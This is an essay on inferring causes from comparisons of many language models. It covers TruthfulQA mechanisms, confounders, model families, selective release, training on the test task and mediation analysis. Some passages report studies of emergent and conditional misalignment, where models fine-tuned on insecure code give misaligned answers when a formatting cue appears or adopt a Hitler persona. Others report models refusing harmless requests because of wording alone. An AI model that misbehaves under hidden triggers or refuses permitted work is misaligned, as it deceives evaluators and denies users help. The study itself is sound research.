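If replacing other text with web text really does make base models less truthful, at least three mechanisms could explain it.

One possible explanation is that models imitate common falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was designed to detect these imitative falsehoods, which it defines as false answers that have high likelihood on the model's training distribution. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to be less truthful because they reproduce their training text better, including its myths, and the largest models in each family generally were less truthful. If this explanation is right, a higher share of web text lowers truthfulness because web pages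 repeat more myths than books and academic papers do.

They also tested whether odd wording, rather than myths, caused the models' errors. They changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, for example by replacing a black cat crossing your path with a white one. Larger models did better on these questions, and paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Both results favour imitation over odd wording as the explanation. However, the link between larger size and false answers has since weakened. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 note by the benchmark's creators, reports that recent base models seem to improve with scale. A network that simply repeated the most common answer should not improve in this way unless the training text had changed, so the frequency of myths may be only part of the explanation.

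Another possibility is that models learn to imitate kinds of authors. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that reliable sources share features such as a formal style, and that a network learns to represent these sources as a group, called a truthful persona. Given a question, the network infers which kind of author is likely to be writing and continues as that author would. Casual web prose would then make it more likely to answer like someone who believes a myth, even if it had also learned the correction.

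The researchers tested this on Alpaca, a small instruction-trained model. A simple classifier used Alpaca's activations while it processed a question to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier's F1 score was about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. Truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automatic judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human raters. Since the training examples didn't contain the answers to the test questions, Alpaca must either have already had many of them or have learned a way of answering that suits this benchmark. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

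A toy experiment linked the persona to the training data. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on equations labelled with an imaginary author, in which each operator had a true and a false meaning. For instance, the true result for 3 and 2 might be 5 and the false result 1. When some authors were reliable on every operator and others on none, the network gave true answers on behalf of a reliable author even for an operator that author had never used. It showed no such consistent pattern when each author was reliable on only some operators. In the networks with a truthful persona, classifiers could read both the true and the false answer from the activations before the network gave either. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but real web pages don't come with a token that identifies the author. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the features behind a persona in a large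 model might be superficial.

The remaining possible explanation is that models with little web-like output are more familiar with the question-and-answer format and the style of a careful answer, which has little to do with truth. A model trained on less web text has usually been trained on more of something else, which may include textbooks and exercises full of questions and answers. Liu and colleagues found that recent models trained on synthetic data, such as Phi and SmolLM, generate more question words. They also count instruction data and text laid out as a chat in their "reference" category.

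Answer style can raise a model's score on this benchmark. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The true answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. A simple classifier given six such surface features, but not the questions, identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A model that had only learned to expect "No" after a leading question would therefore score higher. The paraphrasing test doesn't rule this out, because it changed only the questions.

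### What would tell them apart

The confirmatory runs cannot distinguish between imitation, personas and familiarity with the format as explanations. Cutting web text from 90% to 30% of the mix probably removed repeated myths and careless authors and added textbook-like writing, all at the same time, so each explanation predicts higher accuracy. None of them predicts that the margin loss should be best at 50%, although noise could explain that under any of them. More seeds would give a better estimate of the total effect, but they would not show which mechanism produced it.

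Telling the mechanisms apart requires experiments in which they would produce different results. In the table below, "the gap" means the difference in TruthfulQA score between a model trained on little web text and one trained on a lot.

| Experiment | Imitation of falsehoods | Inferred persona | Familiar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct half of the benchmark's myths in the web pages, keeping their style | Scores rise on the corrected half only | Little change, and similar in both halves | No change |
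| Fine-tune both models on true answers to unrelated misconceptions | The gap remains | The gap mostly closes | The gap closes |
| Fine-tune both on plain trivia, worded like the benchmark's answers | The gap remains | The gap mostly remains | The gap closes |
| Score both on answer pairs that match in style | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap shrinks |

These predictions are simplified, and the mechanisms could operate together. For example, correcting a large number of myths would make casual authors more reliable, which would also change the personas.

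Some existing results resemble rows of this table. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on two ordinary question-answering datasets as a control, and its truthfulness did not improve (24.4% and 37.8%, against 39.0% before). This counts against the idea that practice with questions is enough to improve truthfulness. But they did not word those answers like TruthfulQA's, and they note that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. The experiment also used a single model, so it could not test whether such practice closes the gap between low-web and high-web models.

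Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was truthful on 58.1% of questions when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor, compared with 20.4% under the standard prompt. However, the professor prompt also said that he replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and TruthfulQA counts such replies as truthful. Answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer, so the result is weak evidence that the professor persona brought out knowledge that the standard prompt did not.

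Studies that rewrite web pages come closer to a direct experiment on the training data. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), a model trained on web text that another language model had rephrased scored 44.0% on TruthfulQA, and adding ordinary web text lowered the score to 40.5%. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten pages to raw ones raised accuracy from 18.5% to 21.3% in a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 23.4% to 26.6% in one with 7 billion. Both results are in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' finding, and the differences are several times larger than in their runs. A rewriting model may correct misconceptions, as *Rephrasing the Web* suggests, but it also tidies the style and can change the layout. These studies, too, therefore vary all three possible causes at once.

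*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two ways of rewriting web documents, one into clear prose like Wikipedia's and the other into questions and answers. Researchers could run a finer test by applying both to identical pages, checking that the same false claims remain in each version, and comparing the models trained on them on TruthfulQA. If familiarity with the format matters most, the model trained on questions and answers should score higher. If personas matter most, the model trained on encyclopedic prose should score higher. If the models mainly repeat common claims, the two should score about the same.

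The test in the last row of the table requires no training. *Judging by the Cover* includes a subset of 476 answer pairs on which the surface features are almost useless (52.2% accuracy). Across 14 open models, rankings on the subset correlated 0.915 with rankings on the full set, so answer style probably doesn't explain most of the differences between those models. Anyone with the 92 base models could score them on the same pairs to check whether the association with web-like text remains.

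## When does an association across models reflect an effect of training at all?

Imitation, personas and familiar formats are worth telling apart only if web text does make models less truthful. The association that Liu and colleagues found across 92 models could instead come from another difference between those models, from similarities between models in the same family, or from developers' decisions about which models to release. Researchers can address most of these problems, but some of the methods require information that only developers have.

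### Capability and release date

General ability is a likely confounder because, as *Safetywashing* found, it correlates with both training compute and many safety scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample, with a single general factor accounting for 75% of the variance in a factor analysis of 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Release date may also be a confounder, as in the web-text example.

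The simplest adjustment is the partial correlation. It is the correlation between X and Y that remains after we subtract from each the part that C predicts with a straight line:

r_XY·C = (r_XY − r_XC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²)(1 − r_YC²)).

Suppose X is the amount of post-training a model has had, Y is its resistance to jailbreaks, and C is its general ability. In an invented sample, X and Y correlate 0.6, X and C correlate 0.8, and Y and C correlate 0.7. The partial correlation between X and Y, controlling for C, is then (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09. The association almost disappears because developers in this example give more post-training to more capable models, which are also better at spotting tricks.

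The adjustment works this well only if we measure ability accurately. If 20% of the variance in our ability score is noise, its correlations with X and Y shrink to about 0.72 and 0.63, and the partial correlation is 0.28. Most of that is confounding that adjusting for the noisy score didn't remove, but a reader might mistake it for a modest effect of post-training.

Adjustment can also remove too much. Post-training may make a model more able, and the added ability may be why it resists jailbreaks better. Ability is then a mediator on the path from X to Y, not a confounder. The three correlations could be the same as before, and the formula would again give 0.09, but the adjustment would now have removed most of a real effect. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases. A researcher can avoid this mistake by adjusting for the base model's ability, which post-training cannot have changed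 because the base model came first.

A recent experiment on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad answers in one domain makes a model misbehave in others, shows how easy it is to mistake part of an effect for a rival explanation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that the misbehaviour spread further for tasks that the model had learned well beforehand. Poorly learned tasks may have been harder to corrupt in the first place, so the researchers also measured the spread relative to the misalignment in the training domain. The trend was weaker but did not disappear. However, the difference in how easily tasks are corrupted is arguably part of the effect. If fine-tuning takes hold better on a well-learned task and the misbehaviour spreads further as a result, the unadjusted trend is the better estimate of the total effect, and the adjusted trend includes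 only the part that arises in other ways. The experiment compared tasks within one model and had only six data points, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons of models.

### Shared ancestry

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented data on marriage and descent in 350 cultures, and used associations in the data to argue that societies evolve through a general sequence of institutions. Francis Galton objected that cultures may share a custom because one borrowed it from another or because both inherited it. In that case the 350 cultures are not 350 separate pieces of evidence. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem.

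Language models can also be alike because they share a source. A developer may build a dozen models on one base model, or train a model on the answers of another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, pairs agreed 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. But after adjusting for accuracy and other features, the study found that pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture 7.6 points more.

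To see what this does to a comparison of models, suppose we have 30 models in six families of five. Each developer uses one type of reward for its whole family, so the training feature never varies within a family. Suppose also that the part of the safety score that the feature doesn't explain correlates 0.8 between members of the same family. For n models in families of m with a within-family correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

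n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 7.

To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 with 30 independent models, but about 0.75 with seven. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore look like strong evidence (p ≈ 0.005) if we treated all 30 models as independent, but weak evidence (p ≈ 0.25) if we allowed for the families. Adding more models from the same developers barely helps, because having 20 models in each family would raise the total to 120 but the effective number only to 7.4. To learn more about the type of reward, we need more families.

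One remedy is to cluster the standard errors by family, although these are unreliable with only a few families. Another is to give each family its own baseline in the regression, called a random intercept. *Computational Typology* (2025), on the comparison of human languages, warns that such intercepts capture only part of the dependence, because they ignore the branches within a family and assume that members are equally closely related in every family. Linguists increasingly use methods that work from the whole family tree. Economists and psychologists have been slower to deal with the problem. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for non-independence between nations. Its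 simulations suggest that most of the usual controls do too little to prevent false positives.

AI researchers have an advantage over linguists because developers often state which base model they started from. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controls for the base model as a common confounder across more than 1,500 leaderboard models, and infers a causal chain from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. This result depends on further assumptions, such as that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities, and it describes how abilities affect one another rather than how training affects them.

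Researchers still have to decide which models belong to the same family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) counts Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as separate families, although Meta made the second from the first. That may suit a study of how scores grow with size, but a correction for ancestry based on those labels would treat the two models as unrelated. Some relationships are also hard for outsiders to detect. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated connection between the two, and anyone sorting models by company would count them as independent.

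Similarities between related models can also affect the measurements. A language model that judges others accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. In *IatroBench*, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored its own answers along with its competitors', a bias like this could be mistaken for the effect of a difference in training.

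Differences between model families can even reverse the direction of an association. In the invented data below, three developers have each released three models, with different shares of safety examples in their post-training data.

| Family | Share of safety examples | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 2%, 3% | 10%, 9%, 8% |
| B | 4%, 5%, 6% | 16%, 15%, 14% |
| C | 7%, 8%, 9% | 22%, 21%, 20% |

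Within every family, each additional point of safety examples goes with one point fewer harmful answers. Across all nine models, however, the share of safety examples has a correlation of +0.88 with harmful answers, which makes safety training appear harmful. This could happen if developer C started from a base model more prone to harmful answers and added safety examples in response. We can remove such differences between families by subtracting each family's average from its members' values before calculating the correlation. But this leaves nothing to analyse if the feature is constant within families, as the type of reward was in the earlier example. It also assumes that models in one family differ mainly in the feature we care about, which is often untrue.

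### Bundled choices

Developers rarely change only one thing between versions of a model. Suppose a developer cleans the pretraining data, adopts a new reward for harmless answers and adds a filter on outputs, and the rate of harmful answers falls from 12% to 4%. The new reward might account for anywhere from none to all of that drop.

More models don't help if every developer makes the three changes together. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be 1 for models with the new data, reward and filter and 0 for models without them, and let the regression be

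Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃.

If the three variables are always equal, the data determine only the sum b₁ + b₂ + b₃. In practice the variables will differ for a few developers, but perhaps too few to estimate each coefficient precisely. When two features correlate 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, so a sample that could otherwise have detected a moderate effect of either feature is too small.

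Researchers faced this problem before language models were widespread. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes a simulated world for testing artificial agents on tasks from animal psychology. It considers two agents with different learning algorithms and different training curricula. If one succeeds more often, the comparison is between "the entire package of algorithm and curriculum combined".

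Sometimes the combined effect is all we need to know, as when a company plans to copy a competitor's whole recipe. To find the effect of each of the three changes, including any that work only in combination, a developer would have to train models with all eight combinations. That is affordable for small models and perhaps for short stretches of post-training, but hardly for pretraining at full scale.

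### Missing details and missing models

Researchers often don't have a value for X. The simplest response is to study only fully documented models, but developers who publish their data are probably unusual in other ways, and few of them make the most capable models.

Another response is to estimate what developers haven't disclosed. The 92-model study did this from samples of each model's output, and *IatroBench* did it from public statements about safety training. Random errors in these estimates weaken the association. When half the variance in our estimate of X is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as about 0.42. Errors that aren't random can create an association where none exists. For example, a developer that says a lot about safety may also test its models more carefully before release, so a ranking based on public statements could predict safe behaviour even if the training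 it is meant to measure had no effect.

A third option is to train a substitute model. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) needed to count words in models' training text. The original training data of RoBERTa, one of the models they wanted to study, isn't public, so they trained their own version on text they had, the Wikipedia articles and books used to train an earlier model, BERT. This gave them complete records of the training text, but for a different model from the one people were using.

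Scores can also be missing, since not every model is tested on every benchmark. *A Latent Variable Framework* combines two versions of a public leaderboard with different benchmarks. It assumes that, among models with the same underlying abilities, whether a score is missing is unrelated to what it would have been, and acknowledges that bias is possible if this is wrong. The assumption would fail if, say, developers submitted a model only to benchmarks on which they expected it to do unusually well.

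Whole models are missing as well, because developers train many that they never release. Suppose that developers train 100 models, and that ability and safety are unrelated, so there are 25 models of each kind:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| More able | 25 released | 25 released |
| Less able | 25 released | 25 withheld |

Developers withhold the models that are neither able nor safe, since nobody would want them. Among the 75 models that outsiders can test, all of the less able ones are safe, but only half of the more able ones are. Ability and safety now have a correlation of −0.5. The release decision alone creates this correlation, but an outsider might conclude that ability makes models dangerous. Any training feature that raises ability would show the same false association with danger.

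A different release rule would produce a different bias. If developers withheld every model above some rate of harmful answers, the released models would differ less in safety, and a harmful training feature would look less harmful than it is. Outsiders who don't know the rule can't tell which way to correct for it. Developers could solve the problem by reporting results for all their serious training runs, including the ones they abandoned. Outsiders can reduce it by using sets of models that researchers trained for study and published together. One such set, the MultiBERTs, consists of 25 models trained on the same data from different random starting points. It helps measure how much models differ by chance, but it can't show the effect of changing the data.

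### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a test score by training a model on material that resembles the test. The crudest version is contamination, where the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Developers can search for this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same content. But such a search won't detect training on thousands of different questions of the same type.

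Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that such practice is legitimate but distorts comparisons. Developers may add questions and answers to the pretraining data, or simply choose whichever data mix does best on the benchmarks. The researchers tested 56 base models on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention these habits. With K for pretraining compute, they fitted

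A = α × max(0, log K − k₀) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of guessing, k₀ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and both were significant with standard errors clustered by model family.

Next they trained every model on the same data for each test. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap between older and newer models shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer significant. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only slightly, as we would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

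Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers gave practice only to copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the lead of newer models over older ones, and giving all the models more practice removed the difference again. The other experiment changed the format of the tests and showed that much of what looked like greater knowledge in the newer models was skill with lettered options. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the continuation format, and newer models had no significant lead on either until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. The newer models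 then led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

In the same data, models trained on both English and Chinese text outscored models trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K at equal compute. After equal practice, there was no significant difference between the two groups. The first comparison alone might have misled someone into recommending that developers add Chinese text.

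In the comparison of English and Chinese, practice is a confounder or a bundled choice, depending on why the developers who used Chinese text also gave their models more practice. In the comparison of older and newer models, practice is a mediator, because the release date influences how developers train, which in turn influences the score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the fine-tuning to bring every model to the same level of practice, then estimate the remaining direct effect of the release date. That effect was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2), so the GSM8K estimate is compatible with a direct effect of about six points in either direction. The method also assumes that every model got enough practice that more would make no difference, and that practice after pretraining works much like practice during it. On a harder version of MMLU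 with ten options per question, the same practice reduced the gap only from 3.6 points to 2.4. The researchers suggest that practice with four options was poor preparation for ten.

Safety benchmarks are vulnerable as well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues quote the leaderboard's maintainers, who noted that some developers' instruction data included TruthfulQA. But giving every model the same practice is a doubtful remedy when the outcome is a behaviour rather than a skill. If we trained every model to refuse harmful requests before measuring how often it refuses them, we would erase the difference we wanted to study. For behaviour, it seems better to change the test instead, by reformatting it or writing new items that nobody can have trained on.

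### Confounders that nobody recorded

Adjustment for confounders, however elaborate, requires a record of them. If Z stands for all the recorded confounders together, the general formula is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

We compare models that have the same Z but different X, then average the results over the values of Z, weighting each value by how common it is. The left side describes the result of an intervention, while the right side uses only observed data. They are equal if Z blocks every path through which a common cause could link X and Y, and includes nothing that X affects. This is the assumption of no unobserved confounding, which Elazar and colleagues call "strong and untestable".

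One study examined how language models complete statements of fact. Asked to finish a sentence about where Barack Obama was born, a model might name Chicago merely because that city appears most often with his name in the training text. The direct test would be to change the text and retrain the model, which the researchers considered impractical. Instead, they diagrammed the causes they thought relevant, counted how often names occurred together, and, for each name, compared the one that appeared with it most often to the next most frequent. They estimated that appearing most often with a name raised the chance that BERT would choose a word by 18.5 percentage points.

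This estimate depends on the diagram being correct. For example, the formula for this effect doesn't adjust for how common each place name is in the text as a whole. A model that tends to predict common words would also choose Chicago more often, so part of the 18.5 points could come from that tendency. Elazar and colleagues also had many cases, since each combination of a fact and a wording counted as one. Among a few dozen models, there may be no two that differ in X but match in everything else recorded.

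Nobody can prove that no confounder is missing, so it is more useful to ask how strong a missing one would have to be to explain the association. This is called sensitivity analysis. Elazar and colleagues recommend it but leave it to future work. The classic example is a 1959 paper on smoking by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. If smoking had no effect, a hidden trait could explain this only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and no one could point to such a trait.

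Partial correlation allows a similar calculation for models. Controlling for a hidden confounder U reduces the correlation between X and Y to zero if r_XU × r_YU equals r_XY. U could therefore fully account for a correlation of 0.6 if it correlated at about 0.77 with both X and Y, or a correlation of 0.3 if it correlated at about 0.55 with both.

Correlations of 0.77 would be unusually high in many fields, but not in comparisons across AI models. In the factor analysis of 156 models, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on the single general factor, so each correlated at least that strongly with general ability. If a safety test resembles an ability test, its association with a training feature is therefore fragile unless the researcher has measured ability well. Ability is less of a problem for behaviours that have little to do with it. If a safety outcome correlates only 0.3 with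 ability, then ability alone can't explain a correlation of 0.6 with a training feature, because the feature would have to correlate 2.0 with ability and no correlation exceeds 1. Other hidden causes could still explain it. The most worrying may be how much care a developer takes over safety in general, which nobody has measured and which probably affects both its recorded training choices and its models' behaviour.

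## If the effect is real, why does a comparison of variables still hide the mechanism?

Suppose researchers have ruled out confounders, shared ancestry and selective release, and a training feature does make models safer. They know its total effect in the tests they ran, but not whether the effect will be the same elsewhere, which depends on how the training produces it.

### One test result, two mechanisms

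In a hypothetical example, one kind of safety training cuts the rate of harmful answers on a test of harmful requests from 40% to 20%. The researchers chose at random which base models to train, so the training caused the drop, but it could have done so in at least two ways.

Under mechanism A, the model has become less likely to give harmful answers, however someone words the request. It gives them to 20% of each kind of harmful request.

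Under mechanism B, the model refuses whenever a prompt contains certain wording, such as "for a novel I'm writing", and is otherwise unchanged. Half of the test prompts contain this wording. The model never gives harmful answers to those, and still gives them to 40% of the others:

0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 40% = 20%.

A spreadsheet with one test score per model would be identical under A and B. But suppose that only 5% of the harmful requests in real use contain the wording. The rate there is 20% under A, and under B it is

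0.05 × 0% + 0.95 × 40% = 38%.

A company that expected the training to halve harmful answers would see them fall by only two points. Testing more models would not reveal the problem, because if the training works through B in every model, a thousand models would still score about 20%. Randomisation doesn't help either, since the training caused the drop whether or not it worked through B.

Something like mechanism B does happen in real models. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 already altered to refuse very little and fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each request. For example, a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions.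 After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With ordinary harmless instructions added to the training, it refused 71.4%, and this fell to 45.4% when the researchers reworded the requests to be much less like the originals. The model had apparently learned to refuse partly because of harmless wording and topics. The figures are rough because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but the differences are large.

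A hidden condition can also work in the opposite direction, so that certain wording brings out bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour beyond the training domain, in versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. When the researchers mixed helpful chat into the training data, misaligned answers to the standard test questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mix. Anyone who compared the models on the standard questions alone would have concluded that a little helpful chat prevents the problem.

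The dependence on wording can also be gradual. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), this kind of fine-tuning has less effect on answers to prompts that are further from the fine-tuning data, as measured by the base model's activations. The average rate of misaligned answers therefore depends on how many test prompts are close to that data.

### Effects that cancel or average out

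A total effect can also mislead when a training feature works through several paths at once. Suppose training on human feedback makes a model better at recognising harmful requests, which lowers the rate of harmful answers by 15 points. It also makes the model better at following instructions, so the model completes harmful tasks it used to fail at, which raises the rate by 15 points. A comparison of models would correctly find a total effect of zero, and a developer might then drop the training as useless instead of keeping the improved recognition and looking for a way to limit the other change. The balance between the paths may also differ from model to model. If a base model already follows instructions well, the second path might add only 3 points, and the same training would lower the rate by 12.

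Averaging over models that respond differently causes a similar problem. If the training lowers the rate by 30 points in half of the models and raises it by 10 in the other half, the rate falls by 10 points on average, even though no model's rate falls by that amount. A comparison of released models can't easily reveal this, because each model either had the training or didn't, so we can't compare the same model's score with and without it.

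Dubiński and colleagues found such differences between models. In one experiment, they trained models on examples in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching purposes. When they later worded test questions in a similar way, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%, so the average of 3.7% describes neither model. Copies of one model can also differ. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 several times, with different random seeds, on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, along with a system prompt meant to stop the model from adopting that persona in general. When they later told the copies "When roleplaying, be funny!" and asked for their name, some never answered "Hitler", while others did so up to 90% of the time.

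### Splitting a total effect

If researchers can measure a suspected mediator, they can use mediation analysis to try to estimate how much of the total effect passes through it. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) explains the method's definitions and assumptions for political scientists, and both also apply to AI models.

Let X be 1 if a model has had the safety training and 0 if it hasn't. Let M be how well the model recognises harmful requests, and write M(1) and M(0) for the values M would take with and without the training. Finally, let Y(x, m) be the rate of harmful answers when the training is x and the recognition is m. The total effect is

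Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The natural indirect effect is the part that passes through recognition. We keep the training in place and change recognition from its untrained level to its trained level:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)).

The natural direct effect is everything else. We add the training but hold recognition at its untrained level:

Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

Adding the two cancels Y(1, M(0)) and leaves the total effect. "Natural" means that M takes whatever value it would have had with or without the training, rather than one a researcher picked.

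In the halved-harm example, Y(0, M(0)) is 40% and Y(1, M(1)) is 20%. Suppose a trained model with an untrained model's recognition would give harmful answers 32% of the time. The indirect effect is then 20 − 32 = −12 points and the direct effect is 32 − 40 = −8 points, so 60% of the effect passes through recognition.

We could also split the effect the other way, by asking what an untrained model would do if it had a trained model's recognition. If the answer is 36%, the indirect effect is 36 − 40 = −4 points and the direct effect is 20 − 36 = −16 points. These also add up to −20, but now only 20% of the effect passes through recognition. The two splits differ because, in this example, recognising a harmful request has little effect unless the model has also learned to refuse it. The share of an effect that passes through a mediator may therefore have no single value.

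The 32% is also a figure that nobody can observe in ordinary data, because it belongs to a model that has had the training but recognises harmful requests as if it hadn't. (Researchers sometimes try to create such a hybrid by altering a network's activations.) Otherwise they have to infer the figure from other models, which requires an assumption that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

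- Among models with the same recorded characteristics from before the training, X is as good as random.
- Among models that also have the same value of X, M is as good as random.

Randomly assigning the training secures only the first part of the assumption, because it doesn't randomise M. Larger base models, for instance, might recognise harmful requests better and also give fewer harmful answers for unrelated reasons. Researchers can adjust for size because it was fixed before the safety training began, but they can't adjust in the same way for something the training changed. If the training also made models follow instructions more literally, and this affected both recognition and harmful answers, the second part of the assumption would fail even if researchers had measured how literally the models followed instructions perfectly. This problem is probably common in language models, since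 one training run changes many things at once.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the method with an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay, who randomly assigned people to read different news stories about immigration. A story that stressed the costs of immigration and pictured a Hispanic immigrant made readers 19.5 percentage points more likely to want less immigration. Imai and colleagues estimate that 10.5 points of this effect passed through the reader's anxiety and 9.0 through other paths. But anxiety was not randomly assigned. Fearful people may have become more anxious and already been more opposed to immigration, in which case the 10.5-point estimate is too high.

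Imai and colleagues show that we can get even the direction of X's effect on Y through M wrong if we infer it from two experiments, one that randomises X to find its effect on M and another that randomises M to find its effect on Y. The table below adapts their numerical example to AI models. X, M and Y are each either 0 or 1, and Y = 1 means that the model gives a harmful answer.

| Share of models | Effect of X on M | Effect of M on Y | Effect of X on Y through M |
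|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 60% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The two experiments would correctly find that X raises M on average and that M raises Y on average. But X prevents harm through M on average. Combining the two findings would wrongly suggest that it causes harm, because the positive average effect of M on Y comes entirely from the 60% of models in which X doesn't change M. That average can't be used to infer what M does in the models where X does change it.

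### Adding the mediator to the regression

In practice, many researchers simply measure M and add it to the regression as another column. They fit three equations:

Y = a₁ + b₁X

M = a₂ + b₂X

Y = a₃ + b₃X + gM

They then take b₂ × g as the effect through M and b₃ as the direct effect. With ordinary linear regression, the two always add up to b₁, so the results look like a proper division of the total effect whether or not M has any effect.

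Suppose that M is a score for recognising harmful requests, and that it has no influence on harmful answers. The safety training, which researchers again assign at random, raises the score by 20 points and separately lowers the rate of harmful answers by 20 points. The base models also differ in some quality U that nobody has recorded. Each point of U raises the recognition score by one point and lowers the rate of harmful answers by one point. With e for random variation in the recognition score, the true equations are

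M = 50 + 20X + U + e

Y = 40 − 20X − U.

If U and e vary equally and independently, then half of any unexplained difference in recognition is due to U on average. A regression of Y on X and M uses M as a clue to U, and with enough models it gives

Y = 65 − 10X − 0.5M.

The estimated effect through recognition is 20 × (−0.5) = −10 points, and the estimated direct effect is also −10. A researcher would report that half of the benefit comes from better recognition and might advise developers to train recognition by itself, which would achieve nothing. Including more models would reduce the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting the error.

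The regression fails here because U makes the errors in the equations for M and Y correlate. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis based on that correlation. In the immigration study, the estimated effect through anxiety loses statistical significance once the correlation exceeds 0.34 and falls to zero at 0.43. In the invented example the true correlation is −0.71, but a researcher who didn't know about U couldn't learn that from the data. The analysis also doesn't cover confounders that the training itself has changed.

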